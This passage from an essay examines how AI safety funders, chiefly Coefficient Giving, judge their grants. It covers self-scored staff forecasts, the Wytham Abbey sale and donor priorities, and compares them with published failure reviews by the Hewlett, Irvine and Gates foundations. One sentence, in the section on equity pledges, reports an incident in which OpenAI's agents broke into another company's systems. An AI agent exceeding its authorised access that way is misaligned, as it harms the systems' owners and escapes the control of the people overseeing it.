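Reviewers could also disagree about which jobs to count as successes. The letter says that MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies, and treats this as good news. Some critics of the OpenAI grant, which the letter does not mention, see safety-minded people joining such companies as one of the main harms.

Berger discloses in a footnote that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. The first grant came six years earlier, so her job cannot explain it, but it gives him a personal reason to think well of MATS now. He didn't have to disclose this, and the organisation has generally not publicised such ties since 2017.

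The letter concludes from MATS and an early housing group that some of the best grants did not look especially promising at first. Any funder that has made thousands of grants will have a few like that. To learn whether small grants to projects that look unpromising usually succeed, readers would need to know how the other small AI grants from 2019 turned out.

### Forecasts that staff score themselves

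Coefficient Giving does collect one kind of evidence that covers failures as well as successes. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, it has recorded numerical predictions about its decisions since early 2016. For example, a grant investigator might write that she is 70% confident a group will hire two researchers within a year. When the year is up, someone marks the prediction true or false.

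*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. Staff had marked 382 of these true and 361 false, and had set aside 115 without assessing them. The other 487 were overdue.

Prieto first looked at calibration. A person is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they gave an event more than a 90% chance. Those events happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such predictions.

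He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. Untrained volunteers in their first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, though on different questions.

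So the staff knew roughly how uncertain they were, but were not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto relayed Muehlhauser's explanation that staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes. Better predictions would take longer, and he wasn't sure they would be worth the time.

The person who made a prediction usually also marked it true or false, because the investigator is the one in touch with the grantee. Prieto listed this first among his caveats and said that people might choose easy questions or settle doubtful cases in their own favour, perhaps without realising it. The advantage over 50% guesses is small enough for this to matter. If staff had wrongly marked 61 of the 743 predictions (8%) as true, each made with 70% confidence, correcting them would eliminate the advantage. The 487 overdue predictions could have the same effect. If they averaged 0.30 once scored,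 the combined score would be 0.25, the same as for 50% guesses.

There is no sign that either happened, and staff who wanted to make themselves look good would surely have reported a better score than 0.217. The obvious improvement would be for a colleague to re-score a random hundred predictions using the grantees' reports.

The larger limitation is that an investigator's predictions could all be correct for a grant that made the world more dangerous. In 2017, for example, she could have predicted correctly that OpenAI would remain a leading laboratory. Prieto's examples of questions include whether a group would have staff in two more European countries, whether an expert whom Open Philanthropy trusted would call a grantee's work very good, and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. None of these concerns counterfactual impact. The first is about a fact, and the other two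 test how well an investigator can predict opinions close to her own.

Even so, the forecasts are a better safeguard than most funders have. An investigator who wrote down a 30% chance of success cannot later claim that she knew the project would work. Berger reported in 2025 that staff still make and track such predictions. But Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a new accuracy figure since 2022, when 1,448 predictions were not yet due. About three quarters of its predictions were for less than three years ahead, so most of those 1,448 must have come due by now. An update could cover about three times as many predictions and report accuracy for AI grants separately, which Prieto's post did not.

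In the 2025 letter, Berger calls Karnofsky's early view of AI "very prescient in hindsight", but the forecast is hard to grade. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If such AI arrives by 2036, a forecast of exactly 10% would get a poor Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Karnofsky gave only a minimum, though, and a Brier score needs a single probability. He deserves credit mainly for acting on a chance that most other philanthropists ignored.

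### Wytham Abbey

Open Philanthropy's best-known regret concerns two grants it recommended for the charity Effective Ventures to buy, renovate and run Wytham Abbey, an old country house near Oxford. The grants totalled £17.3 million, about $23.2 million at the time. The house was to host conferences and retreats for people working on global catastrophic risks. Many of these people worked on AI, but the grants were not AI grants.

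The idea reached Open Philanthropy when FTX was promising enormous sums to the same causes. Berger wrote in 2024 that his organisation had been predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would give away tens of billions of dollars. With that much money expected, a venue that saved time and effort seemed worth its price. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants, which is the amount of good it must expect from each dollar, and the abbey no longer met it.

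Berger did not think this made the grant a mistake. He argued that if a funder's expected funding halves and all its old grants still look good, it was not spending aggressively enough before. That defence is sound as long as the funder had good grounds for its forecast, but Berger did not explain how Open Philanthropy came to expect tens of billions from FTX.

Berger, who was co-chief executive when Open Philanthropy made the grant, regretted not objecting to it. He had stayed silent because he saw no major risk to the institution. He failed to foresee that critics would mock the abbey as an "effective altruist castle", which hurt the reputations of many people who had nothing to do with it. His admission is about an omission and how the purchase looked, though buying a mansion would normally count as an error of commission.

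Berger was right that the damage to other people mattered, and he admitted the mistake under his own name. A forum reader of *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* praised him for acknowledging a mistake, which the reader called difficult and uncommon. But journalists and forum users had already been attacking the purchase for more than a year. Berger risked little by agreeing that it looked bad, and his admission didn't reveal a new failure.

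Open Philanthropy also reviewed whether the abbey was worth running, and a staff member described the review in the forum thread *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*. Max Daniel did the new evaluation instead of Claire Zabel, who had investigated the original grant and sat on the board of Effective Ventures. He considered how much the abbey saved on events that would have happened anyway, how many events happened only because it existed, and whether its setting made them better. He concluded that its running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would now pay for those benefits. Under the funding bar Open Philanthropy used when it made the grant, the benefits would comfortably have justified the costs.

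Daniel then compared keeping the building with selling it and investing the money elsewhere, and recommended a sale. His account is the fullest public retrospective of a single grant in this part of Open Philanthropy's work. He had not made the grant himself, he explained his method, and he separated the original decision from the decision about whether to sell. But he gave no figures for the costs or benefits, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

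Oliver Habryka thought the sale was driven by public relations rather than cost-effectiveness. He said Open Philanthropy staff had told him that reputation was now a core part of how they chose grants. He runs a similar venue, so he knew the economics but also had an interest in how funders treat such venues.

Daniel answered that reputation was among his ten most important considerations but not among the top three, and that it mattered mainly because some organisations might avoid an event at a notorious address. He also said he had expected senior staff, and possibly Tuna and Moskovitz, to look unusually hard at any recommendation to keep funding the abbey and to be more likely than usual to refuse, which partly supports Habryka. This expectation probably affected how much time he was willing to spend trying to save the project. A reviewer who expects resistance to a conclusion may look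 less hard for reasons to support it, even if every step of his analysis is honest.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had sought the funding, said he had underestimated the cost of staff and maintenance, and that there had been somewhat fewer excellent events than he had hoped. But he thought the project was improving, and guessed that keeping it open would look unwise in 2026 but wise in the early 2030s.

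Nobody can check that guess now, because Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025. The price was £6 million, about a third of the £17.3 million from the two grants. Some of the grant money had gone on renovation and running costs, so not all of the difference is a loss on the property, but the charity confirmed that it had sold for less than it paid. It preferred to use the money at once rather than wait for the market for country estates to recover.

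The most detailed regrets in these letters are about Wytham Abbey, starting late on lead and hiring slowly. None of them is about an AI grant that Berger wishes the organisation had not made.

### What the donors will pay for

Berger also wrote in his 2024 letter that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved. Some kinds of decisions that staff had recently made on their own would now reflect the couple's views. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy only recommends grants and does not control the couple's money.

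That June, Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas. One subject that lost support was the moral status of digital minds, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter. Moskovitz explained on the forum that supporting an area drew on his reputation, time and attention, among other things, as well as his money. Berger later wrote that Good Ventures was open to work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few other small areas, which it would consider case by case.

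The donors' choices about which areas to fund make the organisation's record harder to interpret. When a funder drops a grantee, outsiders tend to assume that the grant went badly. But a grantee dropped after June 2024 might have done excellent work on a subject the donors found embarrassing or tiring to defend. Donors may spend their own money as they like, and a couple who cannot defend an area in public might reasonably leave it to somebody else.

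Good Ventures' withdrawal from digital minds may not mean that the work there was poor. Manifund counts its 2023 grant to Rob Long, who works on digital minds, among its best. If Manifund is right, Good Ventures left the field just as it was becoming productive. That would be another error of omission, caused partly by concern for reputation rather than a shortage of staff.

### Hoffman's charge

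In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017), the writer Benjamin Hoffman made the broader accusation that effective altruist organisations attracted money and trust by promising to do an unusual amount of good, then treated the money and trust as evidence that they were doing it. He compared them to a three-year-old whose parents had promised her stickers for good behaviour, and who proudly covered the whole chart with stickers herself.

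Hoffman compared this to a confidence game and to a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays early investors with money from later ones and the apparent profits attract more people. In his account, as Open Philanthropy moved into speculative programmes whose results were hard to measure, its estimate of its own effectiveness went up. Its main donor relied largely on Open Philanthropy's own opinion of how effective it was.

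Readers disagreed about how much of this was fair. In the LessWrong discussion of *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, one reader roughly agreed with many of the criticisms but thought the long passage on confidence games led people to expect an accusation of deliberate fraud. Another asked what was wrong with a funder raising its estimate when it moved to projects with a higher expected value. A third objection was that Moskovitz and Tuna were too close to the organisation for Hoffman to portray them as outsiders who had been taken in.

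Years later, a forum writer restated and endorsed Hoffman's argument in *Money can't buy the smile on a child's face*. A critic replied in the LessWrong discussion of that post that people making some large mistakes would explain the same facts, without assuming that the organisations were systematically deluding themselves.

The Ponzi comparison doesn't fit because Coefficient Giving does not need new donors to keep its promises to old ones, and Moskovitz and Tuna, who helped found it, know what it does. The reader who defended speculative grants was also right, for the reasons Karnofsky gave in his essay on hits-based giving.

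But the speculative grants also produce less evidence that could correct the estimate, and later events have supported this part of Hoffman's argument. Coefficient Giving can now commit more than thirty times as much to AI in a month as it did in the whole of 2016, but it has published little since then to show which of its AI grants worked. Staff forecasts are a partial answer to Hoffman because they show that the organisation checks some of its expectations against events, though the staff do most of the checking themselves.

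His point about the donors also still applies. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, and Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving. She may well ask its staff hard questions, but the couple have no separate team to tell them whether the answers are right. They could easily afford one, since three people with access to the internal documents and the freedom to publish would cost a tiny fraction of what Coefficient Giving spends on AI in a month.

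This will matter more as Coefficient Giving takes on other donors, who did not help to build it and know it mainly through lists like the one Berger's team made for the rebrand. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before.

### Shares promised to a malaria charity

Many of the next donors may owe their fortunes to AI. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and predicts it will be one of the two main channels for the wealth created by Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock market listings. The article cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the listings would produce $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

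Coefficient Giving also invests in AI companies, because some safety work happens at businesses that cannot take a grant or would rather sell a stake. In October 2026 it promised to give away any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies. As standard practice, the shares will go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The stated reason is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds.

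This is a sensible safeguard. A funder that owned part of an AI company would profit if regulators regulated the company lightly, and would have a reason to describe the investment as good for safety. Immediately giving the shares away removes most of that incentive before anyone knows what they will be worth.

Some of it remains, because the recipient is a charity that Coefficient Giving already gives large grants. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $212 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, its largest ever. Suppose it would normally give the foundation $100 million in some future year, and the donated shares bring in $60 million. It could cut its own grant to $40 million, leave the foundation no worse off, and have an extra $60 million for other causes. It would then have gained from the rise in the shares almost as if it had kept them. Coefficient Giving could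 prevent this by promising not to reduce its other grants in response.

Owning shares will also tempt people to judge safety investments by their price, as Manifund did with Timaeus. If a safety company's shares rise tenfold in value, the profit will buy many mosquito nets. A reviewer should count that benefit, but would still have to judge the company's safety work separately.

The pledge does not cover what donors own. Even if Coefficient Giving holds no shares in Anthropic, it has reason to hope that the people who do will stay rich and keep trusting its advice. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points to Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Groups like Redwood may increasingly depend on money made from the companies they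 investigate. Coefficient Giving would have a similar problem if it published a frank review of its AI grants, because some of the donors it hopes to win over work at companies the review would have to discuss.

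## Foundations outside AI that published their failures

No AI safety funder appears to have published a full review of a large AI grant that failed. In other fields, the Hewlett, Irvine and Gates foundations each paid outsiders to examine a programme that had cost at least $20 million, and the disappointing results were made public each time.

### Hewlett's three neighbourhoods

In 1996 the Hewlett Foundation started the Neighborhood Improvement Initiative to reduce poverty and develop local leaders in East Palo Alto, West Oakland and the Mayfair area of San Jose. The foundation spent $20 million on it over ten years, then asked two community development specialists, Prudence Brown and Leila Fiester, to find out what had gone wrong. They interviewed about two dozen people inside and outside the foundation for a 64-page report, *Hard Lessons about Philanthropy and Community Change*. When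 it released the report, the foundation called the initiative "an acknowledged disappointment".

In *Let's Stop Reinventing Potholes* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007), Paul Brest and James Canales, then the presidents of Hewlett and Irvine, explained why they had made their foundations' failures public. In West Oakland the project soon collapsed because residents distrusted outsiders and local leaders quarrelled with each other and with the funders. The other two neighbourhoods gained some lasting organisations, but residents' lives improved much less than Hewlett had hoped.

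Neither the article nor Hewlett's announcement gives a figure for that improvement. Hewlett had begun without a clear definition of success, and it added tools for measuring results only towards the end, when it was too late to change course. It could therefore say it was disappointed, but not by how much. Open Philanthropy was better prepared in 2017, when it wrote down three questions before funding OpenAI. Yet Hewlett published a review and Open Philanthropy did not, so a vague standard is a weak excuse for not publishing one.

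Hewlett kept making grants in poor parts of the Bay Area, and Brest said the report would guide them. EPA Today's *Making Community Improvements* (2007), a local summary, gives the report's conclusion that this kind of work does not suit every foundation. Hewlett also regularly discussed failure. Cohen's *Foundations Embrace Failure* (2011) describes what seems to have been an internal competition in which each grantmaking department picked one grant that had fallen short and analysed why.

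### Irvine's after-school programme

The James Irvine Foundation's CORAL initiative, which began in 1999, was the largest in the foundation's history. It was meant to improve the schoolwork of low-achieving children in five Californian cities by paying for after-school programmes, at a planned cost of $58 million over eight years. Walker (2007), in *Midcourse Corrections to a Major Initiative*, traces its problems to the planning stage. Staff told the board in 1998 that there was no need to test whether such programmes improved academic performance, because research already supported them. Walker found that this support consisted of correlations, strong advocacy and inspiring stories.

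Irvine tried the idea in Pasadena first. Progress was slow, and local groups resisted the targets staff wanted, such as reading at grade level by fourth grade. Staff concluded that future cities needed more planning time and help from consultants, and Irvine expanded to four more. Some trustees had doubts, but one told Walker they had been too polite to press them.

Youth Today's *Is Reading Fundamental After School* (2008) names SRI International as the evaluator at the time. SRI delivered its first major report in May 2003. With a few exceptions, SRI rated the programmes' quality as low. Apart from homework help, none had direct educational content. Enrolment was far below target, and the cost per child was more than twice what public funding could support. Irvine had already spent over $30 million.

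In January 2004 Irvine brought in Public/Private Ventures, a firm with experience of after-school programmes. On its advice, the cities concentrated on teaching reading to third- and fourth-graders who had fallen behind, and cut back most of their other activities. Irvine reduced each city's grant from $2 million a year to $1.2 million and refused to extend the programme. Four of the five cities made the change successfully. Irvine largely gave up its second goal of building local coalitions to campaign for better schools.

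Irvine seems to have avoided the escalation that Staw's students showed, but Walker thought it might have carried on despite the bad results if other things had not changed too. A stock market fall had cut Irvine's assets by 20%, and the foundation had a new president, new programme leaders and new trustees. Staff who worked only on CORAL needed it to continue for their careers, sympathised with their grantees and controlled the evaluation. Candid's *Public Crisis and Internal Struggle The James Irvine Foundation* adds that Irvine was under public scrutiny over its previous president's pay, and that Canales was personally committed to openness.

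Canales had been vice president when Irvine launched CORAL. He said so in the foreword and accepted his share of the responsibility, which makes the review more credible than one in which a newcomer condemns other people's work.

Walker was less independent than Brown and Fiester. He had been president of Public/Private Ventures when Irvine hired it, and he admitted that he was biased towards thinking the correction useful. Irvine let him read internal documents, interview staff and trustees, and reach his own conclusions. His account of the early failure is probably more reliable than his account of the recovery, because his firm managed the recovery but had no part in the failure.

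The firm also evaluated the programme it was helping to run. Its interim finding was that children made more progress in reading where the teaching scored higher on a quality measure the firm had devised itself. Better teaching may have caused the progress, but the better programmes may also have attracted keener children. Irvine published Walker's review in May 2007, before the final results, so it could present the failure as a problem it was already fixing. That is much easier than publishing a failure that shows no sign of recovery.

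Walker recommended that, before starting any large initiative, foundations plan an outside review for its midpoint. Coefficient Giving could do this for its $160 million grant to Resolution. Resolution would know about the review from the beginning, and nobody could take it as a sign that the funder had lost confidence.

### Gates's bet on evaluating teachers

The Gates Foundation made a much bigger bet in November 2009, when it promised $290 million to school districts in Florida, Tennessee and Pennsylvania and a group of Californian charter schools (*Foundation Commits $335 Million to Promote Effective Teaching and Raise Student Achievement*, 2009). The grantees would score teachers using classroom observations and their students' progress, then use the scores to decide on training, pay, promotion and dismissal. The foundation expected this to improve results dramatically, especially for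 students from low-income and minority families.

Gates chose two research organisations, the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research, to evaluate the programme. They started in July 2010, when the reforms were just getting under way (Stecher, Garet and colleagues, 2016, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*). The main outcomes were easy to measure because schools already recorded test scores and graduations, and the evaluators could compare these results with those of similar schools. Gates had also set a target for its education work as a whole, which was for at least 80% of low-income and minority students to finish high school ready for college (Education Week, 2008). But it worked out the details of this programme's yearly progress indicators only after it had chosen the schools.

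*Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, the final report (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018), concluded that the programme had not achieved its goals for student achievement or graduation. *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) put total spending at $597 million, including $237 million from Gates. By 2014–15, students in the programme were mostly doing no better than students in similar schools. High school English had improved in Pittsburgh and the charter schools, but maths in grades 3 to 8 had got worse in the charter schools. Ineffective teachers had become more likely to leave, but effective ones were no more likely to stay.

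This evidence is limited because three of the four states introduced their own teacher evaluation rules during the same period, so the comparison schools went through some of the same reforms. The economist Matthew Kraft, in Education Next's *What Have We Learned from the Gates-Funded Teacher Evaluation Reforms?*, also pointed out that the study covered only seven districts and charter groups and had little data from before the programme. He still thought it ruled out the moderate or large gains that reformers had expected. Greene (2018), in *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*, thought RAND's summary was too gentle, because the full report's results were generally "null to negative". The study is good evidence against a dramatic improvement, but it cannot exclude a small benefit or harm.

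By the end of the Gates Foundation's program, most of the districts and charter groups rated only 1% to 2% of their teachers ineffective. *The Gates Foundation Spent $200M+ Trying to Improve Teacher Performance* (Wan, 2018) quotes the evaluators' suggestion that some principals avoided giving low ratings because teachers could lose their jobs over them. This finding applies directly to funders who grade their own grants, because grant investigators, like principals, have to keep working with the people they rate. If a funder made renewals depend automatically on its investigators' scores, it should expect the scores to rise.

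The evaluators published interim estimates of the effect on students in September 2016. In October 2017, before the final report, Bill Gates announced in a speech, *Council of the Great City Schools* (2017), that the Gates Foundation would stop investing directly in new initiatives based on teacher evaluation. According to Education Week (2017), it had spent more than $700 million on such work by late 2013.

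He didn't mention the programme. He praised results in Cincinnati, Chicago, New York and Washington, none of which had taken part. When the final report came out, the head of the foundation's American work thanked the participants and said it had taken the lessons to heart, but he did not say what the results were (Golston, in *Statement*). The public learned from RAND that the programme had missed its goals, and might never have found out if the foundation had written the review itself.

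Gates put more than $300 million into networks of schools between 2018 and 2025, and rehired RAND and the American Institutes for Research to study them, along with a third organisation, Mathematica. RAND's *Evaluation of Networks for School Improvement* (2026) reports better maths scores and more applications for student aid, but no consistent effect on English scores or college enrolment. Evaluators have a reason to soften bad news if they expect to lose a client by reporting it. By rehiring RAND, Gates gave it some evidence that this would not happen.

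### What made publication easier

All three foundations had circumstances in their favour, and AI safety funders have some of them too.

| | Coefficient Giving | Long-Term Future Fund | Manifund | FTX Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of its AI grants | None known | One, covering two early rounds | None known | None known |
| Something finished to review | OpenAI grant, ended 2020 | Whole fund, closed 2026 | Early regrants | Whole fund, closed 2022 |
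| New leadership | Yes | Yes, at its successor | Founder still involved | Nobody left |
| Secure without new donors | Mostly | No | No | Closed |

An outside author is the easiest of these to arrange. Open Philanthropy hired outsiders to check its land use review, and Coefficient Giving could do the same for AI. Finding somebody qualified and without ties to the field would be harder, but the reviewer need not be an AI safety specialist. Hewlett's cybersecurity policy programme is a closer parallel than schools or neighbourhoods, because much of what AI safety funders do is also building a policy field, and the benefits are similarly hard to measure. In 2022, as the ten-year programme was finishing, Hewlett commissioned an outside firm, Informing Change, to assess what it had contributed to the field, which led to the *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023).

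The Gates verdict was precise because the outcomes could be measured, but Hewlett published its failures without measurable outcomes. Irvine's problems showed up in basic facts, such as how many children enrolled, what each place cost and whether anyone was teaching them to read. AI safety funders can't measure the risk of catastrophe, but they can collect similar facts about the courses and projects they pay for.

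It is also easier for a funder to publish its failures once a programme has ended, because it no longer has to defend the next payment. AI safety funders have had several chances to do this and have mostly not taken them. EA Funds could still do it for the Long-Term Future Fund, since it holds the fund's records and the successor has a new team.

New leadership clearly mattered at Irvine, and GiveWell (2014) reports that Hewlett later said staff changes had given it a good opportunity to reflect on another programme. But new leadership is not sufficient, since Coefficient Giving has had new leaders for more than two years and has not published a review of the OpenAI grant.

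The biggest difference between these foundations and AI safety funders may be where their money comes from. Hewlett and Irvine have endowments, and the Gates Foundation has its founders' fortune, so none of them needed to worry that a bad review would drive away donors. Manifund has to raise money for each year's regranting. Coefficient Giving could lose every outside donor and still have Moskovitz and Tuna, but it is seeking new donors, which will make candour riskier. It would probably find a frank review easier to publish now than in five years.

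The same security also makes it easy for foundations not to publish their failures. Brest and Canales wrote that the public does not generally hold foundations accountable for results, and that grantees seldom criticise them. Many foundations have an endowment and a new president and still publish no account of their failures, so these conditions are not enough on their own to make a foundation candid.

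### How often foundations share bad news

For *Understanding & Sharing What Works* (2018), the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group that studies foundations, surveyed 119 chief executives of foundations that give at least $5 million a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (2018) reports that 37% of them were hesitant to share information about mistakes or failures, and 34% felt pressure from their boards to withhold it.

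With 119 answers, the first figure could be off by about nine percentage points by chance alone. It also measures how willing executives said they were, not how often they published anything. People are likely to overstate their openness in a survey about openness, and certainly not all of the other 63% have published something like *Hard Lessons*.

*When foundations are uncharitable* (Gunther, 2016) summarises an earlier study that also looked at behaviour. Researchers surveyed 145 chief executives and more than 15,000 grantees, and examined over 70 foundation websites. Foundations did fairly well at explaining their goals and how they chose grants. They were much less open about how they assessed their own performance and what had or hadn't worked, although they believed that sharing this would be useful. Coefficient Giving fits this pattern closely, with detailed public explanations of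 what it wants to fund but few reviews of what it has funded.

Some foundations may have nothing to disclose because they don't know what failed. The Center for Effective Philanthropy reported that just under two-thirds of the chief executives in the 2018 survey said they understood well what was working. The center thought it was too simple to assume that foundations were withholding the information. Open Philanthropy may have been in this position after 2018, when it largely stopped reviewing grants in depth. That would make its silence easier to excuse, but its staff would also have had less to learn from than outsiders assume.

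### Harm to grantees

Publicising a failed grant can hurt the grantee, which is a good reason for a foundation to keep quiet. Foundations tend to fund the same organisations, so if one calls a grant a failure, others may stop funding the grantee, as the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Getting More Transparent About Foundation Results* warns.

This is a bigger danger in AI safety than in most fields. Coefficient Giving provides more than half the money, and Rebecca Kagan said that managers at the Long-Term Future Fund tended to defer to its opinion of ambitious new organisations. A harsh public verdict from Coefficient Giving could close a small research group even if the verdict was wrong, whereas Pittsburgh's schools were not at risk of closing when RAND found that a reform had not worked.

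A funder can reduce the harm by waiting until the project is over, letting the grantee reply, and saying how much of the failure was the funder's own fault. Walker did the last of these well. He blamed Irvine for giving local groups too many unfamiliar tasks, and the cities' programmes survived his review. These steps protect large grantees better than individuals. If a funder gave one person $30,000 to study alignment for six months and nothing came of it, the funder may be unable to name the grant without embarrassing her, and readers may learn little from her name.

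But keeping failures private protects funders as well as grantees, and a failed programme can hurt grantees even if nobody publishes a review. Gates paid only about 40% of the cost of its teaching reforms, and schools, federal grants and other sources supplied the other $360 million. Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Failed Experiment for Gates* complained that the foundation could step back and reconsider while school districts dealt with the aftereffects. Those districts, and others considering the same reforms, needed to know the results.

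### Failure as publicity

Cohen suspected that much of the new openness was posturing. He wrote that foundations were congratulating themselves on "embracing failure" while mostly describing programmes that had fallen somewhat short. He also objected that Hewlett had put part of the blame on the neighbourhoods by implying that they had not been ready for what it offered.

He has a point. Hewlett's confession improved its reputation for candour without damaging its finances. But readers shouldn't dismiss a review just because it flatters the foundation, since other funders can use the lessons whatever the motive for publishing them. Readers should be more suspicious when a funder admits only failures that are cheap, old or already notorious. CORAL's review passes this test easily, because CORAL was the most expensive initiative Irvine had undertaken. Open Philanthropy's regret about Wytham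 Abbey does less well, because Wytham Abbey was already notorious.

Foundations also choose which failures to discuss and how fully. In 2014 Hewlett closed an eight-year, $12 million programme meant to get 10% of individual donors to rely more on evidence. The foundation said publicly that independent research had shown the programme would miss its target. But a 2014 opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Hewlett Foundation Should Be More Open About Shuttered Program*, argued that Hewlett had not said enough, despite its reputation for admitting mistakes.

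The Gates Foundation had less choice about whether to publish. It hired RAND at the start and publicly promised to share the programme's challenges as well as its successes, so withholding the results would have been awkward. But the foundation still chose which programme to evaluate.

An AI safety funder could give up that choice too. Coefficient Giving could pick ten of its larger technical AI safety grants from 2025 at random, tell the grantees now, and promise to publish an outsider's report on all ten in 2028, whatever the results. Being on the list would carry no stigma, because nobody would have picked the grantees for doing badly.
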